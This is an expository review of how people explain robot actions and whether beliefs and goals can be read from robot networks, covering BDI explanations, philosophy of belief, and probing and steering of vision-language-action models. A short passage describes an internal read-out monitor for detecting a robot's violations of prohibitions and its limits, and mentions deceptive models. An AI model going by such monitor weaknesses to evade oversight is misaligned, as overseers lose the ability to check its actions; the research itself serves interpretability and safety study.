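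Someone who explains an action by giving a reason assumes that the agent was aware of the reason. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had painted her room if she didn't know he had painted it. The explanation also assumes that the action was rational given the reason. For example, going running is rational for someone who wants to get fit and believes that running will help.

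People also explain some intentional actions by what led to the person's reasons, such as character, upbringing or culture. Malle calls these factors the causal history of reasons. An example is "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy", which doesn't imply that Kim thought "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote".

All of these types of explanation are possible for the robot.

| Type of explanation | Example in the kitchen |
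|---|---|
| Belief as a reason | "It thought the dishwasher was shut." |
| Desire as a reason | "It wanted to open the door before picking up the cups." |
| Causal history of reasons | "It learned from people who open the dishwasher first." |
| Cause of an unintentional event | "A wheel slipped and it rolled that way." |

"Neuron 2,760 was strongly active" can't be a reason in Malle's sense, because the robot didn't take that neuron's activity into account when it chose where to go. A listener would probably hear it as a cause, like the slipped wheel, so it may suggest that something went wrong even if the robot was carrying out a sensible plan.

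The evidence for Malle's theory comes from studies of people. An older theory, which divided explanations into those that cite the person and those that cite the situation, predicted that people would explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their character. According to Malle and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no such difference on average, and their own six studies didn't find it either. But the six studies found differences that Malle's theory predicted, in how often people cite reasons rather than background, cite beliefs rather than desires, and use verbs such as "thinks" and "wants".

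### Do people explain robots in the same way?

According to Miller's summary, Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. To meet this expectation, Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, a robot would have to distinguish its intentional actions from its accidents, and give reasons for the former and causes for the latter. If it put a cup on the floor deliberately, it should explain what it was trying to do, but if the cup fell, it should report that its gripper slipped.

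Thellman and de Graaf also cite a 2019 study by de Graaf and Malle as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same concepts they use for humans. An experiment by Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke also supports this (*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, 2017). They showed 90 Swedish university students pictures and short descriptions of eight events in a kitchen, such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven types of explanation.

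The two groups gave very similar ratings, differing mainly on whether goals and lasting dispositions were plausible explanations. But the students judged still pictures of a robot with a human name and a roughly human shape, and the researchers supplied the explanations. The experiment doesn't show which explanations people would come up with themselves, or whether they would treat a robot that looks like a machine the same way.

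Kopecka and Such (2025) tested both in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, scored out of 100 for human likeness: Toyota's Human Support Robot (10), the small humanoid Nao (46), or Nadine (97), which looks like a woman. Each person read about ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot. The researchers classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as thinking, wanting or perceiving.

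Anthropomorphic explanations made up 64% of the total for the Toyota robot, the most machine-like of the three, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Appearance therefore mattered only a little (the rank correlation was 0.18). People were more likely to mention sensors or scanning for the Toyota robot than for the other two, and less likely to mention a user's instructions the more human the robot looked. They expected a robot to explain itself by its feelings in only four of the 1,800 answers.

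The percentages depend on a broad definition of "anthropomorphic". Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived this. Malle would probably also call it a reason, a belief given without the words "it thought". But someone could give the same explanation for a thermostat-like machine without thinking it has a mind. The answers are better evidence that people expect to hear about facts and purposes than that they think robots have minds. The study also used only one robot at each level of human likeness, so the differences could have other causes.

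### Purpose in explanations of self-driving cars

People explain a self-driving car's actions in terms of purposes, even though the car doesn't look human. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made short animations of 14 traffic situations. In one, a car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, just before a child runs out from behind a truck. They asked 54 people to describe the car's behaviour, and then to explain why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what change to the situation would have made it act differently.

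Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations. They tended to give the highest quality ratings to the explanations they thought referred most to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The quality rating combined how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation seemed. How much an explanation seemed to refer to purpose predicted its quality rating better than mentions of other road users, the road layout or traffic laws did. Even when the first group was asked only for a description, 38% of their answers contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to".

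People accepted causes too, rating explanations from the prompt about influences about as highly as those from the prompt about goals. For a car that stopped at a crossing, an explanation that it wanted to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that the pedestrians had influenced it scored 4.78. Most of the explanations mixed several types.

Explanations about how things could have gone differently scored slightly lower. This seems to conflict with Miller's view that people want contrasts, and with an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, in which people preferred such explanations for a program that decided whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a complex system such as a car more like an agent. But their prompt about goals already contained Miller's type of contrast, because it was about why the car took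 these actions "over different actions". The lower-scoring prompt was about a change in the situation instead. "It would have driven on if there had been no pedestrians" can be true without making clear why stopping was the better choice.

The instructions called the vehicle a "self-driving car" for half of the writers and just a "car" for the others. The wording made no difference to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations or how good they found them. However, the rating questions always called it a self-driving car, so the comparison shows how people write explanations, not how they judge explanations of human drivers.

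A more basic limitation is that the ratings can't show whether the explanations were true. The writers had watched an animation, and the car in it had no decision-making system for them to describe correctly or incorrectly, however convincing their explanations might be.

### Picking out the relevant fact

The dishwasher example comes from a survey in which Wang and colleagues asked 33 students and academics about a robot's unexpected behaviour in up to six kitchen scenarios. For each scenario, people rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. For someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point of surprise would raise that chance to about 77%.

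The 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from 1.93 to 5.62. It may be too narrow, because the analysis apparently treated the 120 responses as independent, although they came from only 33 people. Still, the result fits other findings. *Explainable artificial agents* (Papagni, 2022) identifies the start of an interaction and unexpected events as the situations most likely to call for an explanation.

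The survey then asked people how useful they found six different explanations of the same action, again from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
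| Only the high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only the specific action | 1.53 |

All six explanations were in ordinary language, and none mentioned neurons or motors. According to Malle's theory, people cite goals in their explanations, yet an explanation that stated only the goal was nearly useless. Citing beliefs and goals helps only when it singles out the fact that makes sense of the surprising step. Adding more true beliefs didn't help either, because the listener then had to find the relevant one.

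This seems to contradict the driving study, where purpose was the best predictor of quality, but the people in the two studies probably differed in what they already knew. Wang and colleagues' user has just told the robot to put the cups in the dishwasher, so an explanation that states this goal adds nothing. Gyevnar and colleagues did not tell their raters where the car was going. Someone who walks into the kitchen halfway through the task might also find the goal more useful than the state of the door.

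The survey's participants read descriptions of a robot and saw a still picture of it, but they didn't work with one. Nobody tested whether the explanations they preferred helped them predict the robot's next action. The low scores for the goal and the action are hard to dismiss, but the difference between 4.38 and 4.06 might not appear among people working with a robot in a real kitchen.

### How a belief-desire-intention agent answers

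A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can draw this type of explanation from its memory. Its beliefs are statements about the world that it treats as true, such as "the dishwasher door is closed". Its goals are the results it is trying to achieve. It also has a plan library, which is a collection of ready-made plans that a programmer has usually written in advance. Wang and colleagues define each plan as a set of three things:

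π = (τ, γ, β)

Here τ is the event that triggers the plan, such as a new order from the user. The context condition γ lists what has to be true for the plan to apply. The body β is a sequence of steps, each either an action or a smaller plan. When an event matches τ and the agent's current beliefs B satisfy γ, the agent adopts the plan, which is then called an intention.

With a few details filled in, the dishwasher case works as follows:

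1. The user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. This triggers a plan called storeUsedCup, which becomes an intention.
2. The first step of that plan is a smaller one, openDishwasherIfNeeded. Its context condition is dishwasherDoor(closed).
3. The robot's stored beliefs include dishwasherDoor(closed), so it adopts the smaller plan too. The body of this plan is navigateTo(dishwasher) followed by openDoor(dishwasher).
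4. The program keeps a list of the actions that the user would expect at each point. Driving to the dishwasher isn't on it, so the program prepares an explanation. It also adds the action to the list, so that it won't explain the same thing every time.
5. To find the relevant facts, the program collects the context conditions of the current plan and of the larger plans it belongs to. Then it looks ahead for the first action that will change one of those conditions, which is openDoor(dishwasher).
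6. The result is the condition dishwasherDoor(closed) together with the two actions. A simple template can turn this into "I am going to the dishwasher to open it, because the door is closed."

The explanation comes from the same data the robot used to choose the action. If the stored belief had been dishwasherDoor(open), the smaller plan would not have applied, and the robot would have gone on to fetch the cups.

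The stored belief might still be wrong, perhaps because the camera mistook a slightly open door for a closed one. "Because the door is closed" would then be false, but "because I thought the door was closed" would be true and would point the user to the error. Malle and colleagues treat these as two ways of expressing the same reason and say the choice between them mainly serves social purposes. For a robot with unreliable sensors, the "I thought" version has the practical advantage of separating what the robot had stored from what was in the kitchen.

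The explanation in step 6 also omits the fact that the robot can't open the door with its hands full. The user wondered why the robot didn't go to the table first, and the closed door alone doesn't explain that, because the robot could have fetched the cups first if it could open the door while carrying them. If the programmer knew it couldn't and simply put the steps in the right order, that fact isn't among the conditions that the program collects. The robot can't report it unless the programmer writes it into a context condition. A BDI agent's explanation can therefore be faithful and still omit the reason for the order of its steps.

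Wang and colleagues built a working version in Jason, a programming system for BDI agents, with a simulated household robot, but have not yet tested its explanations on users. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) describe how such agents typically explain past actions by keeping a log of their earlier beliefs, goals and actions and selecting from it when someone asks. They note that the selection matters because not everything in the log helps to explain an action.

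All of this requires someone to write the plans and choose which facts to store. A robot that uses a single network to turn camera images directly into movements has no plan library to consult. Some systems combine the two approaches, using a symbolic program for planning and networks for perception or movement.

### Hearing more than the robot can do

When a robot says "I thought the door was closed," people may assume that the thought is more than a stored statement. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, argues that "belief" and "intention" mean much less in BDI programs than in everyday life. If a person intends to get through a door and can't open it, we expect them to try another way or ask for help. A BDI robot will do this only if its program provides for it. Someone who hears that the robot "wants to keep the kitchen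 tidy" may expect it to pick up a broken glass, even if no plan in its library covers glass.

People can talk about a robot's beliefs without thinking that it has any. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke compare this to watching a Donald Duck film, where the viewer understands that Donald is angry without believing that he exists. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which people predict a system by treating it as if it acted rationally on beliefs and goals, doesn't require them to think it really has beliefs either. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few human-robot experiments have set out to study whether people think robots really have minds. Studies of how people explain robots therefore can't establish how many people mean this language literally.

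There is better evidence that people can be wrong about what a robot knows. In an online experiment described by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a Pepper robot. While the robot was looking away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. 19% of the participants explained what the robot did next by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots generally can't represent what people are thinking, so this explanation credited Pepper with an ability it probably lacked.

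Participants who had mistakenly credited Pepper with this belief were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a later task about dividing resources. The experiment doesn't show that the belief caused this, since people who readily see minds in robots may differ in other ways too. Most participants didn't make the mistake, even though the video encouraged it.

De Graaf and Malle draw the opposite conclusion about mental language. According to Bridewell, they argue that people can judge correctly how far to trust an AI system only if it explains itself in everyday psychological terms. Each argument can be right for some sentences. A user who hears "I thought the door was closed" knows which fact to check, and a BDI agent can back up the statement with an entry in its memory. "I wanted to help you" gives the user almost no information about the next case and suggests a concern for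 them that the program may not have. Kopecka and Such propose that robots might use less human-sounding explanations where people are likely to overrate the robots' abilities. This seems most useful for robots that look like Nadine.

### Explanations that have to be true of the robot

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a robot working among people has to give explanations that accurately represent how it operates. They reject explanations that merely make its behaviour seem understandable. In their view, people may need to know what caused an action, what purpose it served and which social rules the robot took into account. For example, a user might accept that the robot opened the dishwasher because it was shut, but still ask why it blocked the doorway with the dishwasher door while someone was carrying hot soup.

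One example is a robot that patrolled a public boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but the buttons didn't do that, and the robot continued its patrol. If the bystander had been able to ask why it wouldn't call the police, a useful answer would have described the robot's job and what it was able to do. A friendly but invented reason could have left the bystander waiting for help that wasn't coming.

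Accuracy matters just as much after a failure. Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot may drop an object because its grip failed or because it mistakenly detected a command to let go. The two failures look the same to an observer, but the first calls for a new gripper and the second for better speech recognition. A robot that always gives the most reasonable-sounding explanation would hide the difference.

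Standards bodies have begun to turn such demands into checkable requirements. IEEE 7001, a standard from an engineering association, sets out levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training materials. At level 3, the system must briefly explain its most recent activity when the user asks. At level 4, it must also be able to explain what it would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't require the same level for every robot, so a manufacturer or customer still has to decide which one is appropriate.

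A BDI agent could meet the level 3 requirement by reading from its log. For level 4, it could change its stored belief about the door and see which plan it would then adopt. A manufacturer could make a network-controlled robot produce a fluent sentence about a closed door whenever someone presses a button, but that alone would not satisfy Arnold and colleagues.

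## Can beliefs and goals be found inside a robot's network?

A robot that runs on a single network has no stored entry such as dishwasherDoor(closed) for an engineer to look up. To check whether such a robot "thought the door was shut", the engineer would first have to decide what would make that claim true, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

### Two accounts of belief

On one account, the robot believes the door is shut if people can predict what it does by treating it as a believer. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the intentional stance and compares it with two others. From the physical stance, people predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as its designer meant it to. Almost anyone can predict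 when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

A user who takes the intentional stance towards the robot treats it as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have. Dennett's rule is to include every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The user works out its desires in the same way, then predicts that it will act to further them given its beliefs. If the robot's job is to load cups and it has had a clear view of a shut dishwasher, it ought to believe that the dishwasher is shut and ought to open it. Dennett holds that a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. In his view, whether it believes something is an objective fact, and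 the success of the predictions is the evidence for it.

One advantage of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals is that nobody needs to see inside it. When Lee Sedol played Go against the program AlphaGo, he couldn't predict its moves from its code. As Bridewell points out, he could only ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do, even though nothing in AlphaGo's structure corresponds to a desire to win.

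Critics object that the account counts too many things as having beliefs and goals. Dennett applies the strategy to thermostats and clams, and even to lightning, which an electrician had described as wanting to find the best way to ground. A harder case is a machine that looks up each response in an enormous table, which the philosopher Ned Block used in 1981 to argue that a system's inner workings matter to whether it is intelligent. A robot with a big enough table could behave exactly like one that keeps track of the door, but it would turn towards the dishwasher for different reasons, or for no reason at all. The robot that merely copies people's usual order of work raises the same problem on a smaller scale, though testing it with an open door could distinguish it from the robot that keeps track.

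On the rival account, a system believes that the door is shut only if it has an internal representation with that content, and the representation functions as a belief, which includes being available for drawing conclusions and choosing means to an end. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a representation's content comes from its function. A system represents that the door is shut if it has a part whose function is to be in a certain state only when the door is shut, and the part is in that state. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down and away from oxygen-rich water, which is toxic to them. Dretske would say that the magnets represent a direction but that the bacteria have no beliefs, because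 belief requires a whole set of such systems, partly learned and ready to guide behaviour.

The encyclopedia illustrates the main objection with Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. If surgeons found no representations there, few people would conclude that he didn't know how football works.

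The stricter account is still more useful for explaining a particular decision. The user in the kitchen wants to know what led the robot to turn. Finding an internal state with the right causal role would answer that, whereas predicting the turn successfully would not.

### What an internal belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the stricter account into four conditions for language models. They look inside the models partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs fail. An economist can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one pays a dollar if true, but a language model has no use for money. Robots give observers more behaviour to go on than language models do. The conditions can be met to different degrees, and they apply fairly easily to a robot in a kitchen.

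| Condition | What it requires | Example for the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The read-out is mostly right where the network should know the answer | It matches the real door when the camera has a clear view |
| Coherence | Read-outs are consistent with each other and survive rephrasing | "Shut" and "open" don't both score high |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | It also works for the fridge and the oven |
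| Use | The network uses the representation as a belief | Changing "shut" to "open" sends the robot to the cups first |

High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe has found a belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Many properties coincide with truth on any usable test set, such as being both true and easy to check online. In the kitchen, "the door is shut" might coincide with "no dish rack is visible".

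Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Passing this test doesn't prove that the probabilities are the model's beliefs, because other things, such as what most Westerners think, are coherent too.

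Uniformity is the easiest condition to dispute. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth in a model's activations could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, but they also say they require uniformity largely because a uniform representation is useful to the people who read it. They accept that a robot that tracked the dishwasher door in one way and the fridge door in another would still, in some sense, have both beliefs.

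Use is the hardest to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on what it is trying to do. A model that aims to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does. Changing a robot's belief about the dishwasher door from "shut" to "open" should send it to the cups if its task is to load them, but to the dishwasher if its task is to close the door. An engineer therefore can't interpret the result of changing a belief without knowing the robot's goal.

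### From concepts to goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability should aim to find a system's propositional attitudes, which include its beliefs and goals. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "the door is shut", with an attitude towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Finding the active concepts isn't enough to identify the proposition, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude has to be identified too, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from trying to cause one.

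Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would list an AI system's attitudes over time. In a toy log for chess, the program has the goal of winning, judges that a certain queen move has a 0.8 probability of winning, and so acquires the goal of making that move. An extended log would also record which attitudes led to others, and this is close to what the user in the kitchen wants.

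According to Chalmers, theories of what gives an internal state its content mostly appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or to use (what it leads the system to do). Probes rely on information, and patching relies on use. Many philosophers think neither is sufficient by itself.

Goals are especially hard to probe for. To train a probe for the door, a researcher needs examples where the door's state is known, which they can get by looking at the door. They have no comparable way to check a network's goal independently of what the network does. Chalmers says that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals for this reason.

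One objection is that AI systems don't have minds, so they have no beliefs or goals to log. Chalmers avoids this by using the terms more broadly. One can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without settling whether it has a mind. This lets the research go ahead, but, as in BDI programs, "goal" then means much less than it does in everyday life. Another possible objection is that attitudes are unnecessary when one can predict everything from the computation. Chalmers accepts that computational explanations will often predict better. But people might not be able to follow such explanations, which also would not show *why* the system acted. The largest obstacle is that, as Chalmers acknowledges, nobody has a complete theory for getting from a network's computations to its attitudes.

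### How a vision-language-action model works

Experiments on robots have concentrated on vision-language-action models (VLAs), the networks that turn images and an instruction directly into movements. Engineers start with a model that already handles pictures and text and train it further to imitate recordings of expert robot control. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe two common designs. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, has the simpler one:

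1. Vision encoders turn the camera image into a row of tokens, which the transformer handles in the same way as pieces of text.
2. The words of the instruction become tokens too, and both sets go into a language model, Llama 2.
3. The model predicts the next token, as it would when continuing a text. But its makers have reassigned some rarely used tokens to stand for amounts of movement, as Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain.
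4. The first such token gives the first number of the action. The model then predicts the others one at a time, and each can depend on everything before it. Together they specify a shift in three directions, a rotation around three axes and whether the gripper opens or closes.
5. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

The second design, which π0 and π0.5 use, adds a separate network called an "action expert". It takes input from the transformer's layers and generates a stretch of smooth movement instead of individual tokens.

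OpenVLA sees one image at a time. If the robot turns away from the dishwasher, the next step's activations need not record that the door was shut, so any belief about the door lasts only while the door is in view. Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (*Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, 2026) say that most VLAs rely on the current view or a short history. After putting an object out of sight, a robot running such a model may go back and try to pick up a similar one. They added a list of 256 numbers that their model updates at every step from the previous list and the latest images and movements. The success rate was 77.5% with this list and 32.5% without it.

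They call the list a "belief", which in engineering means a running estimate of the state of the world. This estimate isn't divided into statements such as "the door is shut". An engineer would have to probe the list for such a statement, as with any other activation, but could at least expect it to persist after the robot turned round.

### Where the instruction takes effect

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, looked for the goal representation in a version of OpenVLA that its makers had fine-tuned on ten simulated tasks. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction determines what the robot should do. The simulator checked at every step whether any of the ten outcomes had occurred, which let them record which task the robot had carried out, regardless of the instruction. With ordinary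 instructions, the robot completed the correct task in 78% of 352 runs.

To locate the goal, they ran the model on one camera image with two different instructions. They then patched activations from one run into the other and scored how far the first number of the action shifted towards its value in the run they had copied from, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch). After layer 8, copying only the activations at the words that differed between the instructions gave a median score of 0.94. This fell to 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.18 from layer 16 onwards. For the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first action token, the score rose from 0.04 at layer 8 to 0.77 from layer 16. The information about the task had moved from the instruction words to the last token somewhere between layers 12 and 16.

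Editing the goal at the last prompt token after layer 16 did not work in tests with the simulated robot in motion.

| Edit | Layer | Runs in which the robot did the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector to the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Patch the prompt once, before the model produces an action | 12 to 20 | 0 of 36 |
| Add fixed vectors at later tokens | 12 to 20 | 0 of 122 |
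| Patch every action token as the model produces it | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch every action token as the model produces it | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The explanation is that the last prompt token produces only the first number in OpenVLA's action. When the model computes the others, it can attend to the instruction tokens, which still contain the original task. Patching the last prompt token at layer 16 moved the first number 95% of the way towards the new task, but none of the other five numbers measured moved more than 4%. The robot would have moved in one direction for the new task and in all the others for the original one.

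The move between layers 12 and 16 therefore applies only to the first number of the action, and it would be misleading to say that the whole goal sits in the last prompt token from layer 16 on. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that the location tracing picked out for a fact in a language model was not a guide to where editing would work. In the robot's network, however, the location did help once Srivastava and Aqlan had worked out how the later numbers get their information.

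### "Do not put the bowl on the stove"

In 120 runs, Srivastava and Aqlan also told the robot not to do one of the ten tasks, using wordings such as "do not", "never" and "you must not". The robot did the forbidden task in 95 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25 without completing anything. In 92 matched cases, it completed the task 76 times when told not to and 81 times when told to. That difference is small enough to be chance, although the data can't rule out that negation lowered the completion rate by as much as 14 percentage points.

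This is close to Chalmers's example about killing humans, and it shows why it matters if a probe misses the word "not". The probe for the goal gave nearly the same reading under "X", "not X" and "please X". A separate probe could tell "not" from neutral words of the same length with 100% accuracy at layer 4 and 76% at layer 28, compared with 50% for guessing. So the network contained the information that this was a prohibition, but that information had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out.

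None of the ten instructions used in fine-tuning contains a negation, so fine-tuning did little to teach the model that "not" should change its movements. That may explain the behaviour, but it doesn't make the robot safer. An observer who took the intentional stance and expected a rational agent to respect the prohibition would usually have been wrong. An observer who expected the robot to do whichever task the instruction mentions would have predicted its behaviour much better, and that approach is closer to the design stance.

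### A goal, or the task that the instruction names?

It is still unclear what Srivastava and Aqlan located. They labelled each ordinary run with the task that the robot eventually completed and trained the probe to predict that label from the residual stream. But whenever the robot failed in those runs, it stalled rather than completing a different task from the one in the instruction. The probe therefore had no examples from which to learn the difference between the task the robot was pursuing and the task it had been given. The same doubt applies to the successful edit at layer 8, because changing the activations of the instruction's words that early may amount to little more than changing the words.

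When the instruction told the robot not to do a task, the read-outs behaved like a label for that task. A monitor that used them to detect violations flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did what the instruction forbade, but it also flagged all 25 in which the robot stalled, so it did no better than a program that searched the instruction for the word "not" would have done.

Srivastava and Aqlan changed the robot's instruction partway through 285 runs. The robot followed the new instruction in only 35% of them. Most of the others stalled, and 23 ended with the wrong task. In 88% of comparisons between runs with the same pair of tasks, the last-layer read-out gave a higher warning score to the run in which the robot failed to comply. The figure for a probe trained to predict success was 74%. If the read-out had merely repeated the new instruction, it would have looked the same whether or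 not the robot complied.

The read-out therefore contains something about what the robot will do as well as what it has been told. But another probe, given only features of the camera image and the words of the instruction, reached 87%. Much of the relevant information may be visible from outside, for example in which object the gripper is already approaching. Since a probe with no access to the network did just as well, the internal probe's success is no evidence for an internal goal. The network may still have one, because we can often guess a person's goal by watching too.

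By Chalmers's account of use, a system wants something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true, so it should change its means when circumstances change. Srivastava and Aqlan mostly varied the instruction and kept the scene. Testing for this flexibility would require keeping the instruction, blocking the usual route to the stove, and checking whether the same internal state leads to a different movement with the same result. The robot might do badly, because in 5 of 24 runs with new combinations of familiar objects and places, it fell back on a similar task from its training, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese.

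The study covers one model in one simulated scene, with 18 runs for most of the edits. Zero successes in 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. The prohibitions concerned whole tasks, so the study doesn't show whether OpenVLA would follow a restriction on *how* to do something.

### Neurons for "slow"

Häon and colleagues looked for concepts simpler than goals in individual neurons of OpenVLA and π0. They studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream, the same approach that revealed the neuron for "John". They translated each neuron's contribution into the tokens it promotes most and called a neuron meaningful if at least 4 of the top 30 followed a common pattern. In small samples from every layer, meaningful neurons were about as common in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, even though π0 was then trained only to produce movements. Fewer than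 25% of the neurons had been repurposed for predicting actions.

To test whether such neurons affect movement, researchers held 10 or 20 that promote words such as "fast" or "slow" at a fixed activation. In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. With π0-FAST, a version of π0, on a real arm, a "low" group made the robot carry a toy penguin along a lower path, but a "high" group had little effect. The "slow" neurons reduced the size of the predicted movements and the "fast" ones did not increase it, but the arm carried out only the unmodified predictions in that test, so it did not show whether the arm would slow down. Putting the words into the instruction had less effect than changing the neurons.

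This is good evidence that some concepts from language still influence movement after robot training. Like other steering results, it doesn't show that a robot moving slowly without steering does so because its "slow" neurons are active. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which are very different reasons for a robot to have hardly moved.

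### Reading positions and choosing objects

Belief-like information is easier to find. Lu and colleagues used linear probes to read more abstract facts from OpenVLA's activations, such as how objects are arranged relative to each other. Buurmeijer and colleagues probed OpenVLA and three versions of π0 for the robot's own state. Their probes explained between 81% and 100% of the variation in the gripper's position. However, some of these models receive measurements of the robot's position as an input, so finding it in their activations is unsurprising. An accurate probe is stronger evidence in OpenVLA, which has to work out the position from the image. Probes for the movement the robot was about to make did worse, especially on recordings of real robots.

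They then used their probes to control π0.5. A linear probe estimates a quantity as W·x + b, where x is the average activation in a layer and W is the probe's list of weights. If the estimate is outside the range that the engineer wants, the smallest change that brings it to the nearest limit is

u = (limit − estimate) × W / ‖W‖²

For example, suppose W = (3, 4), so that ‖W‖² = 25, and the probe predicts that the robot will lift a cup 0.15 metres when the limit is 0.10. Then u = −0.05 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.006, −0.008). Adding this to the activation lowers the estimate by exactly 0.05. If the estimate is already within the range, the controller does nothing. Otherwise, it always corrects the estimate, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot behaves differently. Experiments on a real arm tested whether it does, with 50 runs per method.

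| What the robot should do | No change | Better prompt | Häon and colleagues' method | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot's choice of object is much closer to a goal than its speed is. In the blender task, the unmodified robot took the banana about half the time. The researchers fitted the probe to those runs, and when they shifted the activations in the direction the probe identified, the robot took the banana every time. This is evidence that the activations contain information about the choice and that the network uses it. It is probably the strongest sign in these experiments of something like an intention in a VLA. But the tests offered only two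 objects in a set-up the probe had been fitted to, so they don't show that the same direction would mean "take the banana" in another kitchen. The researchers also counted picking up the object as success and didn't check whether the robot finished the job.

These results are compatible with the failure of fixed vectors in OpenVLA. π0.5 has a different design, and the controller shifts every token in a layer and adjusts the size of the shift to the current activation. It may also be easier to change a nearly even choice than to replace a task stated in the instruction.

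All of these probes test for something a researcher has specified in advance. Swann and colleagues (2026) instead trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and tested the resulting features by adding and removing them. This method could reveal features nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to interpret them, with no known right answer to check the interpretation against.

### Goals and plans in game-playing networks

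Games let researchers look for beliefs and goals that no instruction names. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. Using probes, they could read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations to represent one black tile as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The representation was accurate and the network used it, so it meets two of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions quite convincingly.

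*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) reports something closer to a plan in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, probes could read from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Changing these representations could make the agent follow a different route. They describe what the agent will do several moves ahead, which the current image alone doesn't determine.

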